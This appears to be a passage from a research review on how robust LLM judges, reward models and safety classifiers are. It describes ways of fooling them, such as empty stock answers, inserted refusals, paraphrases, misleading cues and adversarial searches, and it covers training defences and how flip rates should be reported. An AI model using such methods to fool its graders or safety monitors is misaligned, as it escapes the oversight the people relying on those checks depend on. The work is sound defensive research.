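Image classification researchers studied the same question earlier, with many more models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found similarly strong correlations for a range of other natural changes in the test data.

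Robustness to deliberate attacks depended mainly on the training method and did not follow clean accuracy in this way. Yang and colleagues' two networks, for example, were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed greatly in accuracy under attack.

Miller and colleagues noted exceptions to the first finding, including some artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues later showed, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), that better accuracy on familiar data can come with worse accuracy on shifted data. They suggested that earlier studies had missed this because of the models those studies selected. Researchers who compare only well-known judges could miss it for the same reason.

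Reward models seem to follow the first pattern. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared the scores of 17 reward models on five benchmarks and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98, so a model that is accurate on one is very likely to be accurate on another. None of those figures measures resistance to attack, and the Skywork and Llama reward models above show how much resistance can differ between equally accurate models.

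Some specific tests may predict robustness better than an overall score. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models on task performance and on benchmarks of how closely they resemble human vision. A model's average resemblance to human vision was only weakly related to its accuracy under attack, but some individual benchmarks were much more strongly related to it. Many of those benchmarks measured whether a model relied on an object's texture or its shape. The equivalent for a safety judge would be a test of whether it relies on an apology or on the content that follows.

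## Can a judge be made more robust without changing its accuracy?

Extra training can make a judge more robust to particular manipulations with little change in its accuracy. In several experiments, it cut a manipulation's success by half or more while accuracy on ordinary outputs changed by about a point. The protection is usually strongest against manipulations like those in the training data, and one method lowered accuracy on ordinary outputs by up to 5.7 points.

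These experiments are better evidence than comparisons between finished judges, which usually differ in size, training data and prompt. Any of these could explain a difference in robustness. Training the same starting model with and without one ingredient removes most of those explanations. If the ingredient halves the flip rate without changing accuracy, then accuracy did not determine the flip rate. Fine-tuning can even make a judge both more accurate and easier to fool, as Huang and colleagues found with a verifier.

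### reWordBench and training on paraphrases

RewardBench is a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, and leading models get at least 95 percent of the pairs right. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations follow a template, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The rest are specific to one subject, such as adding comments to a program without changing how it runs. Most alterations apply to both answers, so any loss of quality should affect both equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

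All ten reward models in the test, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, lost accuracy. Accuracy often fell below 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, so the alteration was steering the model toward the worse answer. Seven of the ten were classifiers that return only a score. The most accurate of these on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. Wu and colleagues did not design the alterations for any particular model, and they expect a targeted search to lower accuracy further.

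In RewardBench, correct maths solutions always put the final answer in a box, while wrong ones put it under a heading, so a judge can pick the correct solution by its format alone. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from more than 95 percent to 73 percent.

To make a reward model more robust, the researchers trained it to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* with human score *s*, and a paraphrase *y*′, training minimises the average of

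(R(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(R(*x*, *y*) − R(*x*, *y*′))²,

where R is the reward model's score. The first term penalises disagreement with the human score, and the second penalises any gap between the two versions. The weight α was 10. The table compares this model with one trained on the same data without the second term.

| Subset of RewardBench | Ordinary training: original pairs | Ordinary training: altered pairs | Paraphrase training: original pairs | Paraphrase training: altered pairs |
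|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, the alterations lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the paraphrase-trained model's by 8.7. Just over half of that improvement came from the paraphrase-trained model being 4.2 points less accurate on the original pairs. It was only 3.6 points more accurate on the altered pairs. On the safety subset, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though the paraphrase-trained model was worse on both the original and the altered pairs. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a model can reduce it by getting worse at the original task.

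Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less. On Chat Hard, the judge lost 3.1 points on the original pairs and gained 0.5 on the altered ones. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the penalty for inconsistent scores.

Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered pairs is the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to RewardBench. Their next experiment supports this. They had each reward model choose the best of 64 candidate answers, either as the final output or as training data for a chat model. Another language model then compared the results. The results from the paraphrase-trained reward model won more often in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59 percent, although that model was less accurate on the original pairs.

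### Training on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues found the weakness in their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases, which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then tested other judges with ten near-empty answers on five sets of reasoning questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted these answers, beside their macro-F1 on the two VerifyBench tests described earlier.

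| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | F1, main test | F1, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.0% | 74.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 78.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 81.0% |

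Five of these judges have an F1 between 94 and 95 percent on the main test, but their average acceptance rates range from 0.1 to 66.8 percent.

The last three judges share a starting point. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 answers labeled by Qwen2.5-72B. Its F1 was only slightly higher than the larger model's, but it accepted about one-sixtieth as many empty answers. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the gap.

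To train Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues repeated this fine-tuning with 20,000 extra examples. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as incorrect. None of the ten test answers appeared among these examples.

There is little sign that the extra data taught the judge to say "no" too readily. Agreement with GPT-4o was the same for both judges, and agreement with people went from a kappa of 0.91 to 0.90. Master-RM-7B made 11 more errors than Multi-sub RM in 2,000 answers on the main test, but its F1 was 2.6 points higher on the harder test. So the first round of fine-tuning improved both accuracy and robustness, and the additional examples improved robustness with almost no effect on accuracy.

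There was little room for improvement, though, because Multi-sub RM already accepted at most 0.1 percent of empty answers on four of the five question sets before the additional examples. Nearly all the improvement came from the fifth, a set of general reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent.

A larger model is not reliably more robust. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.10, so it barely functioned as a judge. Acceptance was much higher at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, lower at 7 to 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model had the highest agreement with GPT-4o, at 0.92.

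Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts was no more reliable. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped much more on some tasks than on others. On grade-school maths, it cut the larger model's rate from 87.6 percent to zero without any training. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and a judge often needs to see such questions to assess the answers.

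### Ignoring a cue or reversing it

Zhou, Huang and colleagues, who tested 18 judges with misleading cues, also tried to remove the resulting biases through training. For most of the cues, they had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contained a subtle error and displayed the cue prominently. They then trained judges to prefer the original good answer. The table compares judges trained from Qwen2.5-7B by three methods, each with and without these examples.

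| Training method | Additional examples | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, pairs with cues | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that writes its verdict | No | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | Yes | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model, one pair at a time | No | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| | Yes | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Reward model, several bad answers at once | No | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
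| | Yes | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

The flip rate fell by about half or more with all three methods. Accuracy on the original pairs fell by about a point with two of them and rose by about a point with the third.

However, every judge trained on the additional examples did better with the cues than without them. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well with or without them. The cue was usually on the worse answer in both training and the test, so the judges may have learned to mark down answers that show it, which would be a new bias in the opposite direction. Such a judge might penalise a correct answer for citing a source. The rewriting could also have made some altered pairs easier to judge. A test that put the cue on the better answer would help separate the two explanations.

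Results on four other benchmarks suggest that any new bias did limited harm. Three showed no consistent change. On the fourth, JudgeBench, agreement with the correct labels fell by about four points with two of the methods and rose by two with the third.

### A method that raised both scores

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces CROME, a method that does not require developers to name the misleading cues in advance. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The training data also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their length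 or style.

Srivastava and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and tested it on RewardBench and on their own reconstruction of reWordBench. With ordinary training, it scored 80.6 percent on the original pairs and 60.0 percent on the altered ones. With RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions, it scored 82.5 and 64.7 percent. With CROME, it scored 85.2 and 67.9 percent.

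These results show that a judge can become more robust without becoming less accurate, but they are weaker evidence that robustness can improve independently of accuracy, because both rose together. The gap between accuracy on the original pairs and on the altered ones was 17.9 points with RRM and 17.3 with CROME, so CROME's advantage over RRM on altered pairs is mostly what we'd expect from its advantage on the original ones. Despite its higher average, CROME also did worse than RRM on Chat Hard, scoring 68.8 percent to RRM's 72.0 percent.

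A comparison of CROME's variants gives better evidence that robustness and accuracy can be separated. In one variant, a language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style, and the reward model learned to score the rewrite and the better answer equally. This variant did best on the altered pairs, but the version with unrelated questions did best on the original RewardBench pairs, so choosing a variant by its RewardBench score would have missed the most robust one.

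### Do the gains extend to new manipulations?

CROME was not trained on any of reWordBench's alterations, yet it beat RRM on 18 of the 23 that CROME's developers reconstructed. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training also helped with other kinds of alteration. On the reasoning subset, the accuracy loss from paraphrases rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points, while the loss from all other alterations fell from 21.9 to 16.6. Part of that fall again reflects lower accuracy on the original pairs.

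Protection transferred much less well to attacks that search for a weakness. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter reward model in several ways and attacked each version. Three attacks repeatedly edited the worse of two answers until it outscored the better one. One used random spelling and word errors, another used word swaps guided by the model's weights, and the third used natural-looking substitutions proposed by a language model. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the better answer and succeeded if that answer's score rose. Before the attacks, every version ranked the answers to all 100 test prompts correctly, so the attack success rates cover the same items.

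| Trained against | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Random errors succeed | Guided swaps succeed | Natural substitutions succeed | Inserted sentences succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.3% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random errors | 63.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 63.2% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 63.4% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
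| Paraphrases | 62.7% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Several combined | 62.9% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any row, while some attacks became much less successful. Success rates fell most for the attack used in training. Training against random errors also helped somewhat against guided swaps, but natural substitutions still succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against every version. The combined training did slow natural substitutions, raising the average number of steps from 49 to 83.

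Protection against one attack can also weaken a model against another. Tamber and colleagues gave the same training to a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Training it against inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1 to 0.2 percent, but the success rate of guided swaps rose from 97.9 to 100 percent, and they needed fewer steps.

Paraphrase training barely helped here, although it had helped on reWordBench. The most likely reason is that reWordBench applies fixed alterations, while these attacks make new edits until one works. The two studies also used training of different strengths, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

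The protection that training seems to give also depends on how hard the attacker searches. In a model that retrieves documents, strong training against random errors cut the attack's success rate from 72 to 9 percent when the search was limited, but only from nearly 100 to 78 percent when it was longer and wider. Testing with only the limited search would have made the model seem much more robust than it was.

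Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used the search itself to produce training examples. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. If R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, the attacking model's reward was

R₁ − λR₂

whenever R₁ was above the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and a lower amount otherwise. The constant λ was typically greater than 1, to push the search toward answers that the second model rated very low. Against three leading reward models, this attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. It found, for example, that they gave high scores to answers with no punctuation.

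The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and trained a new reward model from scratch. They used disagreement between the reward models as a sign of poor quality instead of paying people to label the answers. In a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attacking model's answers, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers, where disagreement was useless as a sign of quality.

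After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. A chat model could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This is stronger evidence than resistance to a fixed list of attacks, because the attacker adapted to the retrained model in the second round. But it covers only one way of searching for attacks, and the experiments by Tamber and colleagues show that protection against one search can do little against another.

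### When robustness costs accuracy

How much accuracy a judge loses when it is made more robust seems to depend partly on what it has to stop relying on. No correct answer consists of a single punctuation mark, so a verifier can learn to reject such answers without rejecting any good ones. Wording and style may carry some information about quality in ordinary outputs, and a judge that ignores them loses that information, as in the theoretical trade-off described earlier. That could partly explain why paraphrase training lowered accuracy on RewardBench. But accuracy can also fall without the judge getting worse at assessing quality. If a reward model recognised correct maths by the box around the answer, training it to ignore the box would lower its score on the original pairs.

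The subjects in the training data may also matter. Paraphrase training lowered accuracy most on safety, and Wu and colleagues point out that their training data contained no explicit safety examples. But missing subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the data had no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on altered reasoning pairs still improved.

Stronger training may reduce accuracy, but the available results don't show at what strength that would begin. Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each method by how well the model did on ordinary held-out data. Even their strongest settings had to beat ordinary training on that data, so finding no loss of accuracy is partly a result of how they chose the settings. They then used the same settings on an 8-billion-parameter reward model without retuning and again found no loss. The model scored 66.9 percent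 with ordinary training, 67.8 percent with medium-strength combined training and 67.1 percent with the strongest.

Defences added to a finished judge can be more expensive than training, as with the RobustJudge detector that accepted only two-thirds of harmless inputs.

Greater robustness can also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. The more robust 8-billion-parameter reward model, which had the strongest training, was almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary one. Tamber and colleagues used each to train a chat model and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers. With one training setting, Gemini chose the answer from the chat model trained with the more robust reward model in 46.5 percent of comparisons and the other chat model's answer in 42.5 percent. With a second setting, the figures were 45.8 and 38.9 percent.

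## How should a judge's robustness be measured and reported?

A judge's validation report should give its error rates on clean outputs, its error rates on the same outputs after named manipulations, and the sample size for each rate. No single number can replace these, because a judge that nobody should use can score well on any of the usual metrics.

### The case for a separate measure

The argument has four premises:

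1. Some judges read text from people or models that want a particular verdict.
2. A clean F1 score doesn't limit how often such text succeeds.
3. Among judges good enough to use, F1 doesn't reliably show which ones such text fools most often.
4. Testing this directly is cheap.

The first premise covers guards, reward models and the judges that red-teamers use, but not every judge. A judge that grades an archive of old outputs has no adversary, so a test with ordinary changes of style may be enough. The second premise follows from the case of the copied judge with the secret string. Gao ran every test on a single free graphics processor. Human labels are the main cost, but an output that keeps its correct label after manipulation doesn't need a new one. People only need to check a sample to confirm that the labels are still correct.

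The third premise is the most open to dispute. A second figure may be redundant if accuracy and robustness rise together, as they did among the 18 judges in the largest comparison. But the link was weaker among the better judges, and newer results show that it can reverse from one task to another. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges with changes that shouldn't affect a verdict, such as reordering the grading criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate on every task and Gemma 3 4B the least. When the judges marked conversations out of ten, about 12 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts changed, against less than 3 percent of Gemma's. When they compared search answers or checked maths, Gemma's verdicts changed more often than DeepSeek's. These results show that a developer can't assume the second figure is redundant without measuring it, but they don't show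 which judge would better resist an attacker, because none of the changes was hostile.

Another objection, which the evidence supports, is that robustness depends on the threat, so there is no single property to report. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the written policy that a safety judge applies and left the judged text alone. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning affected Gemini 3 Flash much more than GPT-5.4-mini, but adding irrelevant details such as version numbers flipped 10.5 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and 2.5 percent of Gemini's. Developers therefore have to state which manipulation a robustness figure refers to. They can still report robustness, just as they report F1, which depends on the test set in much the same way.

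Once a list of manipulations is public, developers may also train a judge on those manipulations, which can lower its flip rate without protecting it against anything else. The experiments by Tamber and colleagues show how narrow such protection can be. The guard that did far better on public requests than on new ones suggests that clean test sets have the same problem. Evaluators can limit the problem by keeping some manipulations unpublished and by running a fresh search against each new version of a judge. Training on a public list still has some value, because it fixes the weaknesses that are easiest to look up.

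### Comparing the measures

In the table below, *C* is the set of outputs that the judge labels correctly before manipulation. A prime denotes a value after manipulation, and *s* is the score that a graded judge gives.

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | share of *C* that a manipulation turns into errors | Ignores outputs the judge already got wrong |
| Worst-case flip rate | share of *C* that at least one manipulation on a list turns into errors | Depends on the length of the list |
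| F1 under attack | 2TP′ / (2TP′ + FP′ + FN′) | Combines old errors with new ones |
| Change in FNR | FNR′ − FNR | Small if the judge already missed most positives |
| Change in FPR | FPR′ − FPR | Small if the judge already flagged most negatives |
| Score shift | average of *s*′ − *s* | Rises and falls cancel out |

The flip rate and the worst-case flip rate describe different attackers. Each of Gao's four additions alone flipped between 18 and 41 percent of Phi-3.5-mini's true positives, but 57 percent flipped under at least one of them. The 57 percent figure is relevant to an attacker who can see the verdict and try again. An attacker who gets one attempt per item and must use the same addition every time would succeed at most 41 percent of the time.

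The change in FNR can rank judges in the opposite order to the flip rate. If a manipulation hides harmful outputs and doesn't expose any that the judge had missed, then

FNR′ − FNR = recall × flip rate.

The next table applies this to Gao's figures.

| Judge | Recall | Worst-case flip rate | Rise in FNR | FNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 3.4% | 3.3 points | 5.9% |
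| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 57.1% | 37.0 points | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 83.0% | 14.4 points | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 100% | 5.9 points | 100% |

Phi is the most robust of the three prompted models by flip rate but the least robust by the rise in FNR, because it was the only one that caught enough harmful outputs before the attack for its FNR to rise much. The last column is the most useful to someone relying on the judge, since it gives the share of harmful outputs that the judge would miss. For a verifier, the equivalent figure is the false positive rate under attack.

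Researchers also use "flip rate" to measure stability instead of correctness. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts any change from the judge's own earlier verdict, whether or not that verdict was right. The two measures can differ noticeably. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), which tested models answering health questions rather than acting as judges, two models each changed about 19.5 percent of their answers under the same kind of perturbation. One lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8, because some changes were from one wrong answer to another.

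For judges that give marks, Li and colleagues calculate the score difference rate,

SDR = (1/10*N*) Σ(*s*′ − *s*),

where *N* is the number of outputs and the factor of ten puts marks out of ten on a scale from 0 to 1. Their iSDR, described earlier, also subtracts any change in the quality of the output. Both are averages, so a manipulation that raises half the marks by three points and lowers the other half by three has an SDR of zero. Hassell and colleagues instead count the outputs whose mark moves by more than one point. Their audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a conversation whose average mark fell from 9.5 to 2.0 when only the order of the grading criteria changed, which an overall average would hide.

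If the scores are used to pass or fail outputs, the share of outputs that cross the pass mark is even more informative. When Weng and colleagues compared safety scores under original and reworded policies, 2.9 to 7.4 percent of cases switched between passing and failing, even though the rank correlations were high, between 0.86 and 0.94.

### Judges that look robust because they barely judge

The judge from the first section that flags everything has a flip rate of zero, and no manipulation changes its F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set. Only its false positive rate of 100 percent shows that it flags everything.

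A judge that flags everything scores zero on Youden's J, because J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate and both rates are 1. Collot and colleagues recommend J for choosing judges because the difference a judge reports between two models is, on average, the real difference multiplied by J. If one model misbehaves 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.6 will on average report a gap of 6 points.

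Recalculating J after manipulation gives a reasonable one-number summary, though misses and false alarms still need to be reported separately. In the figures from Eiras and colleagues, adding refusals on both sides of harmful and safe outputs lowers WildGuard's J from 0.86 to zero and LLaMA Guard 3's from 0.84 to 0.68. After a request for a safe verdict, Selene Mini seemed to report its verdicts the wrong way round, and its J was −0.8. The negative value means its verdicts were worse than guessing, which a high miss rate alone would not show.

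Some judges are less extreme versions of the always-harmful judge. When Hassell and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B to check maths solutions, harmless changes altered fewer than 4 percent of its verdicts. But when they made correct solutions worse, Gemma detected the change only 9 to 10 percent of the time, although its accuracy on the original solutions was about 90 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 49 to 68 percent. A robustness test therefore also needs changes that ought to alter the verdict, which are harder to construct than harmless ones. Using a different language model to write the changes moved the detection rates for worsened solutions by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the flip rates under harmless changes.

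Reporting recall alongside the flip rate helps readers see when the flip rate is weak evidence. Qwen2.5-3B's flip rate of 100 percent, for example, rests on only 16 cases, and its recall is 5.9 percent. A low flip rate from a judge with low recall is also weak evidence of robustness, because it describes only the few outputs that were easiest for the judge to recognise.

### Checking that a flip is really an error

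A changed verdict counts against a judge only if the correct label stayed the same, and people have to check this. Gao's audit of 80 flips was one such check. Weng and colleagues checked their reworded policies more strictly. Three annotators compared each reworded policy with the original on six aspects of meaning, such as the rule's scope and exceptions, and it passed only if all three found all six unchanged. About 97 percent passed the first time, and the researchers rewrote the rest until they passed.

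The check matters most when a language model makes the alterations. For *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, a model inserted rule violations into 16 records of AI agents at work. Human reviewers had to edit 14 of them.

Part of any flip rate is the judge's own noise, which a single run hides, as *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) warned. Weng and colleagues measure it by submitting each case three times, then calculate

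excess flip rate = flip rate after the change − flip rate on identical inputs.

When policies were reworded, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7.9 percent of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 4.3 percent. But even on identical inputs, GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8 percent of its verdicts and Claude changed 0.7 percent. Subtracting those rates leaves 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Claude, so the rewording affected Claude more.

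Rerunning a judge on identical inputs provides a control but can't replace a robustness test. When judging search answers, Gemma 3 4B changed at most 0.4 percent of its verdicts on identical inputs, but 14 to 16 percent after harmless alterations.

An alteration might also unsettle a judge without pushing it toward the attacker's goal. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) separates the two effects in judges that choose between two answers and then face a challenge to their choice. The measure is

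Pr(verdict favours the target after the challenge) − Pr(verdict favours the target after a neutral request to reconsider).

For altered outputs, adding neutral text of the same length likewise shows how many flips come from the added length alone, much as the neutral sentences did in the experiments on WildGuard.

Evaluators also need a rule for verdicts they can't read. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers for 153 of the reworded policies. Weng and colleagues report an excess flip rate of 7.6 percent when these are left out and 26.6 percent when each is counted as a flip. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* treats malformed answers, and how the evaluation program handles a missing verdict, as part of a judge's reliability.

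### Sampling error and searches

A flip rate from a small sample needs a confidence interval. The usual formula for a rate *r* measured on *n* outputs is

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

Gao's attack through the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 verdicts, so *r* is 0.70 and the margin is 0.16, for an interval of 54 to 86 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 outputs at that flip rate, or 385 at a flip rate of 50 percent.

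The formula fails when the rate is at or near 0 or 100 percent. For 16 flips out of 16, it gives a margin of zero, as if the rate were certain. The Wilson interval handles such cases better and runs from 81 to 100 percent here. If an experimenter applies several manipulations to each output, the results for that output are related, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Weng and colleagues account for this by resampling whole cases instead of individual verdicts.

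A confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of attack. If a search fails on all 30 outputs, we can be 95 percent confident that the same search would succeed on fewer than 10 percent of similar outputs, but that bound doesn't apply to a different search. The HarmBench classifier's interval under Gao's fixed list runs from about 2 to 6 percent, while the attack through its weights had a success rate more than ten times the top of that range. A report should therefore include at least one adaptive attack and state what access the attacker had and how long the search ran. A plot of success against search effort is better than a single figure. Gao's curve flattened before the search ended, which suggests that more of the same search might add little, though a different method could still succeed on the remaining nine cases.

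### Correcting a jailbreak success rate

Red-teamers who know that their judge makes mistakes can correct the success rate they report. Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiply it by the judge's precision:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision.

The result is the share of attempts that produced harmful outputs the judge flagged. It leaves out harmful outputs the judge missed, so it equals the true rate of harmful outputs multiplied by the judge's recall.

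The correction works well for a judge that misses few harmful outputs. In Gao's data, about 45 percent of the 596 outputs were harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged 53 percent, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 gives 44 percent. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 8.4 percent, and multiplying by its precision of 0.94 gives 7.9 percent, which is even further from 45 percent. Both precision figures come from the same outputs as the success rates, which makes the correction look better than it would in normal use.

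Precision changes with the share of harmful outputs, so a figure from a validation set may be wrong for a particular set of attacks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses the judge's error rates instead:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

They show that this estimate remains unbiased when the share of positives changes, as long as the two error rates stay the same. An attack on the judge changes at least one of those rates, so the result no longer applies.

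Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts, and 100 of them produce harmful output. They use Judge A from the first section, which had a recall of 92 percent, a false positive rate of 8 percent and a precision of 92 percent on a balanced test set. The true success rate is 10 percent in every row.

| What happens to the judge | Outputs flagged | Reported rate | Corrected by precision | Corrected by error rates |
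|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 + 72 = 164 | 16.4% | 15.1% | 10.0% |
| Half its true positives flip | 46 + 72 = 118 | 11.8% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| All its true positives flip | 0 + 72 = 72 | 7.2% | 6.6% | 0% |

Without manipulation, the precision correction barely helps, because precision on these attempts is only 56 percent (92 of 164), while the error-rate correction recovers the true rate exactly. When half the true positives flip, the error-rate correction gives less than half the true rate. The precision correction comes close, but only because its two errors happen to cancel. When all the true positives flip, the error-rate correction gives a slightly negative number, which rounds up to a success rate of zero, so a model that had learned to fool the judge would look perfectly safe.

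A judge's error rates can also shift without an attack. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Researchers who measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct another model's score can rank the two models in the wrong order. In one of Fiedler's examples, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The mistake grows as J shrinks, because the correction divides by J. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. It also makes sense to do this for each kind of attack.

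The safest correction uses new human labels from the attack in question. If people label a random sample of the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest, then

true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of unflagged outputs that are harmful.

This holds whatever the attack did to the judge. In the first row of the table, 8 of the 836 unflagged outputs are harmful, and the formula gives 9.2 + 0.8 = 10 percent. The drawback is that harmful outputs are rare among the unflagged ones, so estimating their share takes many labels.

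### What the available tools test

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets with *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One of these, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 outputs on which at most one of their four judges agreed with the human label. To check that these outputs are hard for judges in general, they selected outputs that three judges got wrong and tested the fourth on them. For three of the four judges, accuracy was 51 to 59 percent overall but 17 to 30 percent on the selected outputs, so the judges evidently share many of their errors.

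The dataset is useful for finding those errors, but it is a poor basis for ranking judges. The four judges used to build it are bound to do badly, while a new judge with different weaknesses will look better than it is. The dataset also has no pairs of original and altered outputs, so you can't use it to calculate a flip rate.

ReliableBench, by contrast, keeps the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate, so that researchers can compare attacks with fewer judging errors. Average accuracy on these requests was 70 percent, compared with the 53 or 57 percent reported for all 100, so three verdicts in ten were still wrong. The 70 percent figure may also be too high, because the judges probably did well on some of the 41 requests by luck. A red team that uses only these requests will learn little about the kinds of harm that are hard for judges to recognise.

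*Judge Reliability Harness* generates tests for any judge a developer supplies. It rewrites outputs so that the correct verdict reverses, makes changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or changing the length, and repeats identical inputs. People can accept, edit or reject each generated test. On the agent records described above, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 inserted violations, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each missed 2.

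The paper concludes that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrases do, but the samples are too small to support this. Most tests used ten outputs, and a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 89 percent. On one of the safety benchmarks, the judges did worse on paraphrases than on any layout change. On student essays, they averaged 35 to 53 percent on the layout tests but only 37.5 percent on the test that repeated unaltered essays, so most of the apparent harm may be ordinary inconsistency. The tool also includes no hostile manipulation, so a judge could pass every test and still fail when someone adds a refusal.

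MAWILE, the tool from Hassell and colleagues, alters the judge's instructions and grading criteria as well as the outputs. It is easy to run because it needs no human labels, but without them it cannot detect a judge that is stable but wrong. It also does not search for attacks. Its developers describe a pass as evidence about the conditions tested, not as a general guarantee.

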